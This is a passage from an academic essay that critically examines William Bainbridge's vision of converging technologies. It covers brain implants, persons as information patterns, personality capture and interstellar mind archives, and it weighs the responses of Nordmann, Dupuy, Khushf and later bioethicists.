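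Clark's examples are also much less drastic than what Bainbridge has in mind. Most involve equipment that the brain learns to use through practice and that a person can put down. An implant is harder to undo. Clark describes an experiment published in 2003 in which Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues put 320 electrodes into a monkey's brain so that it could move a cursor, and then a robot arm, using only its neural activity. When the researchers added the arm, the monkey's performance collapsed and took two days of practice to recover.

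At about that time, the 2002 report forecast fast brain–machine interfaces within 10 to 20 years, or by 2022 at the latest. A simple interface came early, in 2004, when surgeons implanted electrodes in Matthew Nagle, a paralysed man who learned to move a cursor by thinking about moving his hand. Fast interfaces are only now appearing, in small trials. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, could speak through a computer almost without delay. Listeners understood nearly 60 percent of his words, compared with 4 percent without the device. The same year, a team led from Stanford decoded sentences that four people with severe paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. In January 2026, Elon Musk's company Neuralink said that 21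 people had joined its trials. Its users move cursors, browse the web and play games by thought, and some have controlled a robotic arm.

The forecast was right about the direction but too optimistic about the date, and it was most wrong about the users. The report's editors imagined interfaces in factories, cars and war, but the people in these trials have lost abilities that most people have, and the implants restore some of those abilities. Healthy people can still talk and type better than any of these devices allow, so they have little reason yet to accept brain surgery.

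### The person as a pattern

Bainbridge's most radical claim is that people are "by nature dynamic patterns of information" (p. 211). He explained it more fully in *Identity Expansion and Transcendence* (Bainbridge, 2014), where he wrote that a person is a particular arrangement of atoms, not the atoms themselves, and that from the inside a person is the data moving through the brain, not the neurons. He thought the old belief in an immortal soul was "not so much incorrect as it is primitive", since an afterlife may exist, but in a computer.

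The idea that a person is a pattern has some merit, since the body constantly replaces its atoms and nobody thinks that people die as a result. But suppose a machine records every detail of a woman named Anna, destroying her body in the process, and transmits the recording to Mars, where another machine builds a new Anna. If a person is a pattern, Anna has travelled to Mars. Now suppose a station on the Moon picks up the same signal and builds a second Anna. Both women remember Anna's childhood, and neither has a better claim to be her. If both are Anna, they are the same person, yet the woman on Mars can have a toothache while the woman on the Moon is asleep.

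If Bainbridge says that Anna is like a novel, which survives as long as one copy does, then someone who shoots the woman on the Moon kills nobody, because Anna lives on. The woman on the Moon would surely object to that. If he says instead that the pattern carries the person only when there is a single copy, then whether the woman on Mars is Anna depends on whether somebody switched on a machine on the Moon. Calling the pattern "dynamic" allows Anna to change over time, but it doesn't help us choose between two women who both continue her life.

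The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a better way out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He held that being the same person matters less than people assume. What matters in survival, on his view, is that someone continues Anna's memories and character, and two women can both do that. Bainbridge could accept this only by giving up the claim that people *are* patterns. He could still say that people should care most about their patterns, but that is a value judgment, which information technology can't prove.

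In his later work, Bainbridge accepted that a self could be plural. In the 2014 paper, he imagines each person as a team, in which a biological leader directs several partly independent programs that act as "secondary selves". His own example is a program he wrote in 1986 to sort survey data. His Apple IIe ran it for up to 36 hours at a time while he slept, so he counted the program as an extension of himself. The program resembles Clark's stick in this respect, but it would not keep its owner alive by continuing to sort data after his death.

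The survival of a pattern also depends on how much of it somebody can record. Bainbridge's method is personality capture, which means recording a person's attitudes, memories and behaviour in enough detail to reproduce them in a computer. For one pilot study he collected 2,000 situations that might stir up emotions and had a volunteer rate each for 20 emotions, which made 40,000 answers. On an eight-point scale, an answer holds at most 3 bits, so the whole record holds at most 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, so even at one bit per connection, the record holds about a billionth as much as the brain. The comparison is crude, since many connections may not matter to who somebody is. But the claim on page 211 is attractive because it is about the whole pattern, and personality capture records a tiny part of it.

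Clark's essay raises another difficulty. Clark thinks bodies can be changed, but also that minds work by constantly using a body and its surroundings. If that is right, copying only the data in the brain leaves out part of how the person thinks. Storing the copy in an archive wouldn't make up for this, though giving it a new body might.

### To the stars

Bainbridge ends the 2007 essay by suggesting that the new civilization should become interstellar. In a separate article for a journal of the life-extension group Terasem, Bainbridge (2007) proposes "Starbase", an archive of recorded personalities that future ships would carry to other planets. People would earn a place in it by helping to create the interstellar civilization, and later generations would have a duty to revive them. The crew would adapt the colonists to each planet, as biological beings, robots or something in between, rather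 than spend time making the planet fit for humans. Later colonists would arrive as radio signals.

Anna's problem is part of Bainbridge's plan, because a radio transmission leaves the original person on Earth and he wanted a great number of ships to go to different destinations. He used the word "infocide" for the murder that religious fanatics would commit by erasing a personality archive. But if a person is a pattern, erasing one archive wouldn't kill anyone as long as another ship carried a copy.

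The distances are also enormous. Bainbridge cited Project Daedalus, a 1970s British design for a fusion-powered probe that would reach 12 percent of the speed of light. The probe would take about 83 years to travel 10 light years and had no way to stop. He thought 5 percent of light speed was more realistic, which would put the nearest star almost a century away. He also saw a social reason for leaving Earth, since believers and "evolutionary progressives" might make peace only by keeping technological immortality off the planet and allowing it everywhere else.

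Bainbridge offered people alive in 2007 something much simpler. He wrote that a person who answers questions in the right software and beams the data into space becomes "a colonist of the universe". He expected grateful people in the future to bring these pioneers back to life. This promise closely resembles what he and Stark called a compensator, with distant descendants in place of God.

By 2014 Bainbridge was much less confident about sending human bodies into space. He wrote that human spaceflight had stalled and that the other planets were too hostile for colonies to pay for themselves, just as Antarctica has research stations but no ordinary towns. At the speed of the Voyager 2 probe, a trip to another solar system would take 50,000 years. His deeper worry was that even if chance produced a world where intelligent life could evolve, nothing guarantees that the same world allows any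 further great inventions. He called continued progress "not merely uncertain but unlikely". This is a strange belief for someone who wants to stake civilization on new technology, but he argued that pessimism is self-fulfilling.

The 2014 paper also has a more generous view of how people without faith can live on after death. They can do so through their children, their contributions to society, or recorded information, and Bainbridge recommends all three. He thinks information has the most room for progress, but the first two already work, and having children would directly help raise the birth rate.

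Prisco, Bainbridge and Meyers (2026) wrote for the same issue of Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*. In one of his articles, Bainbridge suggests that in a few decades it may make sense to send people to other planets as "mindfiles" (collections of data about a person) instead of as bodies. He tested the idea by giving people's questionnaire answers to ChatGPT and asking it to reply as they would.

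Bainbridge reports poor results. One person's list of recent experiences included cleaning a bathroom, washing laundry and caring for a sick child, but when Bainbridge asked the chatbot about recent experiences, it talked about "warm-hearted individuals" and personal growth. In another test he gave it 145 predictions that a respondent had rated unlikely, and it produced a cheerful forecast of routine flights to the Moon. It apparently had the predictions without the ratings, so it presented events the respondent doubted as things to hope for. A better chatbot could avoid that mistake if it had the ratings, and it could certainly write a more convincing character. But it still couldn't accurately describe what the person remembered about the sick child unless somebody had recorded it. Bainbridge suggests that people write a paragraph or more about each of their most memorable experiences.

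The same article includes survey evidence on whether many people would want the interstellar future. In 1986 Bainbridge asked 894 Harvard students to rate 125 reasons for a space programme from 0 to 6. The advancement of science had the highest average rating, 4.46. Room for the human species to expand averaged 2.74. The chance to create "new cultures, lifestyles, and forms of society" in space, which is close to what he proposed in 2007, averaged 1.88, and fewer than one student in ten thought it an extremely good reason.

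## How philosophers and bioethicists answered

Few of the Harvard students wanted new cultures in space. The philosophers who wrote alongside Bainbridge in the 2007 special issue asked whether the plan to create them was a good one. George Khushf discusses Bainbridge's essay directly. Alfred Nordmann and Jean-Pierre Dupuy mainly criticize the wider American programme, and their essays came out at the same time as his, so they are not replies in the usual sense. Some of their arguments still seriously weaken his case, but others do not apply to it.

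### Taking the bundle apart

Nordmann argues that physicists share a subject matter, whereas people define "converging technologies" by the problems these technologies might solve. One name can therefore cover research projects that have little in common. Nordmann wants to separate the projects so that the public can judge each one.

Nordmann (2007), in *Knots and Strands*, applies this to the claim that nanomedicine is more "efficient". The cancer drug doxorubicin illustrates the difficulty. Doctors can give it plain or wrapped in tiny fat particles. In a large trial in women with advanced breast cancer, the wrapped version did much less damage to the heart, but the women lived about as long on either version. Whether the wrapped version is more efficient depends on whether one measures heart damage, survival or cost.

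Bainbridge's bundle is unusually large, including reproductive technology, brain science, redesigned instincts, new governments and starships. Someone who worries about falling birth rates can support the reproductive research and reject the rest. In 2014 Bainbridge described the government-backed work on converging technologies as a social movement promoting a radical change in human identity. This is close to Nordmann's suspicion that shared hopes unite the projects more than shared science does.

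One objection to Nordmann is that some abilities come only from combining technologies. An implant that lets a paralysed man speak needs electrodes, chips, neuroscience and software, so people can't judge it by the electrodes alone. They can still judge the whole implant, because it has a definite purpose, but its success isn't evidence that starships are possible.

Nordmann's advice does nothing about the birth rate, though. If everyone stopped using the word "convergence" tomorrow, Bainbridge would still have his emergency.

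### How far Nordmann and Bainbridge agree

Khushf finds Bainbridge and Nordmann surprisingly close. Both think that myths unite people behind illusory projects, and both trust science to dispel the myths. For Bainbridge the myth is religion, and for Nordmann it is convergence. Both are cautiously optimistic about what happens afterwards, but fear a dark age or "monsters" if the illusions persist. Neither starts from an older ethical or religious tradition, because both think ethics should begin once science has done its work.

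This observation is sharp, but it overstates the similarity between Nordmann and Bainbridge. Nordmann uses science to correct exaggerated claims, but leaves people to deliberate about what they want. He expects every new power to bring new dependencies and new kinds of ignorance. In the abstract of *Converging technologies and human destiny*, Bainbridge (2007) looks for the basis of ethics in "the intellectual unification of science". Nordmann needs science only to test claims, as a chemist might show that a miracle cure is useless, whereas Bainbridge also needs it to establish what people should live for.

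### Dupuy and the human condition

Dupuy is far less hopeful about what follows once science has finished. His argument has four steps, some of which weaken Bainbridge's case more than others.

He begins by denying that ethics is a kind of risk management. An engineer can estimate how often an implant will cause bleeding in the brain, but that estimate doesn't settle whether anyone should want the implant. Bainbridge's case against caution is also risk management, since he treats the collapse of the West as a danger so large that the dangers of technology are almost negligible by comparison. A reader could accept that haste improves the odds of survival and still ask whether the civilization that survives would be worth having. Bainbridge can agree with this much, because he wants a new ethics as well as new machines. The same objection applies to his opponents who talk only about precaution.

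Dupuy next argues that cost-benefit analysis requires a fixed standard of value, which a technology may change. Ventilators, for example, began in the 1950s to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed counting such patients as dead. An analyst weighing the costs and benefits of ventilators in 1950 would have had no settled way to count these patients.

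Bainbridge proposes to deliberately change the standard by which people judge what is good. If people today rated a life in which children sleep apart from their parents at −5, on a scale from −10 to 10, and people with redesigned instincts rated the same life at +5, averaging the scores to zero would settle nothing, because the question is which kind of people there should be. Dupuy's criticism damages Bainbridge's call for a new basis for ethics most at this point, because Bainbridge wants to rest ethics partly on technology's power to do good but would use that power to change what people call good.

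The argument doesn't apply to most medicine, however. A man who regains his speech considers it a gain, and would have considered it one beforehand. When a patient's values are the same before and after treatment, the two conditions can be compared in the ordinary way.

Dupuy then separates human nature from the human condition, a distinction he takes from Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). The human condition is the circumstances, both given and man-made, in which people live, including birth, death, other people, and the things people have built. None of this requires a fixed human nature. Dupuy traces the idea that humans have no such nature from Rousseau and Kant to Sartre, who wrote that "Man is nothing else but what he makes of himself." He sees the hopes for NBIC convergence as a direct continuation of this idea.

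Evidence that brains treat sticks and rakes as parts of the body therefore does not answer Dupuy's objection. It shows that human nature can change, but Dupuy is defending the human condition. Bainbridge conflates the two on page 198, where he promises in one sentence to transcend the "traditional human condition" and in the next to transform "our own nature".

Arendt expected people to rebel against life as "a free gift from nowhere (secularly speaking)" and to want something they had made themselves. Instincts clearly illustrate Dupuy's worry. A woman whose designers strengthened her desire for children could resent them for it, whereas nobody can sensibly resent evolution. Her relationship with those designers would be new and unequal. Parents already shape their children, but a child can question her upbringing more easily than she can question an instinct installed before birth.

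Dupuy is less convincing on death. He believes that limits help give life its meaning. But through most of history, nearly half of all children died before they grew up, and parents had to regard this as part of life. Vaccines and clean water changed that, and hardly anyone thinks they made life less meaningful. Even if Dupuy is right about limits, he still has to explain why dying at 85 is one of them when dying at 5 was not.

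He closes with a story about love that bears directly on Bainbridge. The physicist Heinz von Foerster used to tell it about the Viennese psychiatrist Viktor Frankl. A husband and wife had each survived the concentration camps and reunited in Vienna, but she soon died. Frankl asked the despairing widower to imagine that God would let him create a woman exactly like her, with all her memories, so that the man could never tell the difference. When Frankl asked whether he wanted her, the man thought about it and said no, and after that he began to recover.

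If people are patterns of information, as Bainbridge holds, the widower turned down a chance to bring back his wife. Most people who hear the story think he understood that the new woman would be someone else. His answer doesn't prove them right, and the new woman might have sincerely insisted that she was his wife. But Bainbridge has to say that the widower made a terrible mistake, which is a serious objection to his theory.

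Dupuy finally argues that the dream of replacing birth with manufacture and abolishing death shapes the world even if the science fails. It affects which projects get money and which human traits people come to see as defects. Bainbridge ought to agree. In his own theory of religion, a compensator changes how people live whether or not the promised reward arrives, and he wants technology to take over the hopes people once placed in myths. The two disagree about whether the dream is good for people.

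Dupuy thinks technological convergence leads towards a world without responsible human agency. He recommends imagining that future vividly enough that it seems real and near, so that people act to avert it. Bainbridge treats the fall of the West in much the same way, describing a disaster to prevent it. Since people could imagine any number of disasters this way, each man needs evidence that his is the one to fear. Bainbridge can point to birth rates, but Dupuy has less evidence so far, because brain implants have mostly given paralysed people back some control over their lives.

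### Khushf's open questions

Khushf complained that bioethics, his own field, had grown too piecemeal to deal with disputes like this one. Faced with convergence, he wrote, bioethicists asked whether it contained any topic they hadn't already considered, decided that it didn't, and returned to their usual work. In *Open Questions in the Ethics of Convergence*, he held up the theologian Paul Ramsey as an example of what they had lost. Ramsey valued science, but in 1970 he challenged Jacob Bronowski's idea of a "science-based culture" because he doubted that scientific reasoning alone could supply an ethics. Bainbridge's new civilization, which includes starships, is a later version of Bronowski's idea.

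Khushf wrote one of his ten questions, "Can science save us?", with Bainbridge in mind. He asks what science would save people from, how it would do so, and whether science itself depends on social and ethical frameworks. That last possibility is a serious problem for Bainbridge. Research works only if most scientists report their results honestly and admit their mistakes, so a society needs some ethics before it can have much science. Repeating experiments can catch cheating, as Bainbridge could reply, but only if the researchers who repeat them are honest too.

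Khushf leaves the question open, and he would probably have made more progress by dividing it into parts. Science might save people from infertility, and one day perhaps from ageing, but they could not learn from any experiment what to do with the extra years. Khushf complained about this piecemeal method, but it works rather well on Bainbridge, whose claims about births, faith and morals seem to support one another until somebody checks them separately. Khushf is right, though, that somebody has to ask the large question before anyone can divide it.

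Khushf objected that the American workshops included neither religious believers nor representatives of the traditional humanities. When religious views were prominent, as on the President's Council on Bioethics under Leon Kass, people dismissed the proceedings as antiscientific and parochial. Leaving believers out was odd if Bainbridge was right about the emergency, because by his own account they were the people still having large families and so had practical experience of the problem he most wanted to solve.

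Khushf disagrees with both Bainbridge and Nordmann about timing. He thinks that facts and values are entangled from the beginning of research, so ethics can't wait until the science is done. New technologies also arrive too quickly to wait, and some are hybrids that fit none of the existing rules for drugs, chemicals or devices. In the same issue, Jeroen van den Hoven and Pieter Vermaas give a small example of early ethics. Designers made mobile phones that make a noise when someone takes a picture, which built in some protection for privacy instead of leaving it to a later law. The case for starting early is much stronger for instincts, because a later law can't help a person who already has them.

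Nordmann warns in his essay of a "deadly embrace", in which scholars help to build up the technologies they are supposed to assess. The warning applies to Khushf, who had NSF funding and wrote a chapter in a book that Bainbridge co-edited, and to Nordmann himself, who drafted the European report. Most participants in the debate had a stake in it, though that doesn't make Khushf or Nordmann wrong.

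### Later readers

Little has been written directly about the essay since 2007. Shores's 2009 summary contains no criticism, and other writers have mostly dealt with the essay's themes.

Jeffrey Bishop, a physician and philosopher, wrote in the same journal in 2010 about transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people beyond present human limits. He argued that several of their leading philosophers see the world fundamentally in terms of power and have a theology of their own, with the posthuman as its god. Bishop was writing about these philosophers, not Bainbridge's sociology, but his criticism also fits Bainbridge's essay, in which Bainbridge looks to technology's power for a new ethics and hopes for a creed to replace religion.

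Christopher Coenen, a German researcher in technology assessment, has studied how transhumanist ideas entered research policy, with the NBIC initiative as a main case. He criticises the programme more than the 2007 essay. Coenen traces the ideas back to British scientists of the 1920s, including J. D. Bernal. In a 1929 book, Bernal imagined that altered humans would settle space while the rest stayed on Earth, perhaps in a sort of well-run zoo. Bainbridge's hope that believers and "evolutionary progressives" might make peace by living on different worlds therefore has a long history, though Bernal was more explicit that one group would control the other.

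Ten years after the essay, the journal devoted another issue to transhumanism. In its introduction, *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, Porter (2017) never mentions Bainbridge but develops a problem close to Dupuy's point about values. Communities disagree about what "health" and "enhancement" mean, future people may disagree with everyone alive today, and the technologies themselves will change the meanings, yet transhumanists talk as if the words meant the same thing everywhere and always. In an example Porter takes from Ciano Aydin, another contributor, a brain implant that stores extra information improves memory only if memory is a matter of storing and retrieving information, a view that developed alongside computers. Personality capture has the same weakness, because Bainbridge records what a questionnaire can measure, and it is then tempting to treat the measurements as the person.

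Ioana Petre's article in that issue bears on the redesign of instincts. She objects to genetic changes that pass indiscriminately to all later generations, because nobody knows which traits those generations will value. She accepts that her objection would fail if engineers could control inheritance, for instance by putting the change on an artificial chromosome that stops being inherited after a certain generation. This condition is sensible, and Bainbridge could adopt it without giving up much.

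Porter adds that some values conflict only because of circumstances, while others conflict by their nature. He thinks beauty and equality conflict by their nature, since beauty may need a plainer background to stand out against. This isn't obviously true, because a street of equally lovely houses is still lovely. But the distinction is useful for judging Bainbridge's promised land, where "wisdom and procreation are compatible". If education and large families conflict by their nature, no institution can reconcile them. In Israel, even secular Jewish women have about two children each, which suggests that the conflict isn't of this kind. It also suggests that Bainbridge's goal may be achievable without the transformation of humanity he claims it requires.

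### Bainbridge returns to Nietzsche

Also in Porter's issue, Aydin objects to Bainbridge's favourite image, arguing that Nietzsche's *Übermensch* stands for endlessly questioning and overcoming one's own values, so nobody could become one by installing a device. Bainbridge had already more or less conceded the point in *Burglarizing Nietzsche's Tomb* (2010). He explains that the title refers to people taking Nietzsche's ideas without permission and using them for their own purposes, and he treats Nietzsche as a source of problems that transhumanists must face rather than as a guide.

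Bainbridge worries most about loneliness. Nietzsche withdrew from other people, went mad and died childless. Bainbridge fears the same for transhumanists, because he finds them highly individualistic and unwilling to cooperate for long, and believes they have too few children. He borrows an explanation from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that God is a personification of society. On that view, an atheist has in a sense resigned from the community. Bainbridge, himself an atheist, reports finding in his own research that atheists have unusually weak ties to other people. He also cites Rosabeth Moss Kanter's study of utopian communes, in which the longest-lasting were all highly religious.

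This evidence supports Bainbridge's account of the problem but weakens the case for his solution. If the communities that last are religious, a science-based civilization will probably have trouble lasting. Bainbridge hopes that new kinds of family, including group marriage, will supply the missing social ties, but he gives no example of a secular group in which they have done so for long.

He doesn't mention the 2007 essay, Nordmann, Dupuy or Khushf in this article, so it isn't a reply to them, but in places he does what they asked. He divides the crossing of the abyss into four routes and judges each separately, much as Nordmann would want. The biological route relies on medicine, which he thinks is progressing more slowly than before, and he says that the cell-repairing "nanites" of science fiction have no connection to real nanotechnology. The computational route would move minds into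 machines, and he complains that artificial intelligence is progressing slowly, though it has since advanced much faster. He doubts that the psychotherapeutic route can reshape personalities. The utopian route changes people by changing their society, and he admits that the Soviet Union's attempt failed.

Bainbridge then compares the four routes to strands of a rope bridge that share a load, which suggests that any one of them could be enough, but he also calls all four "equally necessary". The chance of success depends heavily on which he means. Suppose each route has a 20 percent chance of working, independently of the others. If any one is enough, the chance of success is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. If all four are needed, it is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600.

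Bainbridge comes closest to Dupuy when he writes that "love is not part of the transhumanist lexicon" and calls human attachment the chief dilemma transhumanists face. Frankl's widower illustrates the same dilemma. But Bainbridge concludes that transhumanists need better communities for the transition, and he never asks whether attachment depends on the limits they want to overcome. Khushf might have welcomed so much philosophy and opera in an article by an organizer of the NBIC workshops, although Bainbridge ends by suggesting that it may be time to begin to transcend philosophy.

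The article leaves Bainbridge in a weaker position on the basis of ethics than before. He asks how to organize a new civilization "without making the terrible mistakes of Fascism and Marxism", which is the right question for anyone who wants a new creed to unite a society. Yet he also writes that, although he vastly prefers living under the American system, "it is no more moral than the other two". If he has no moral grounds for ranking American democracy above Nazi Germany, he has none for calling those mistakes terrible. Three years after asking science for a new basis for ethics, he had not found one.
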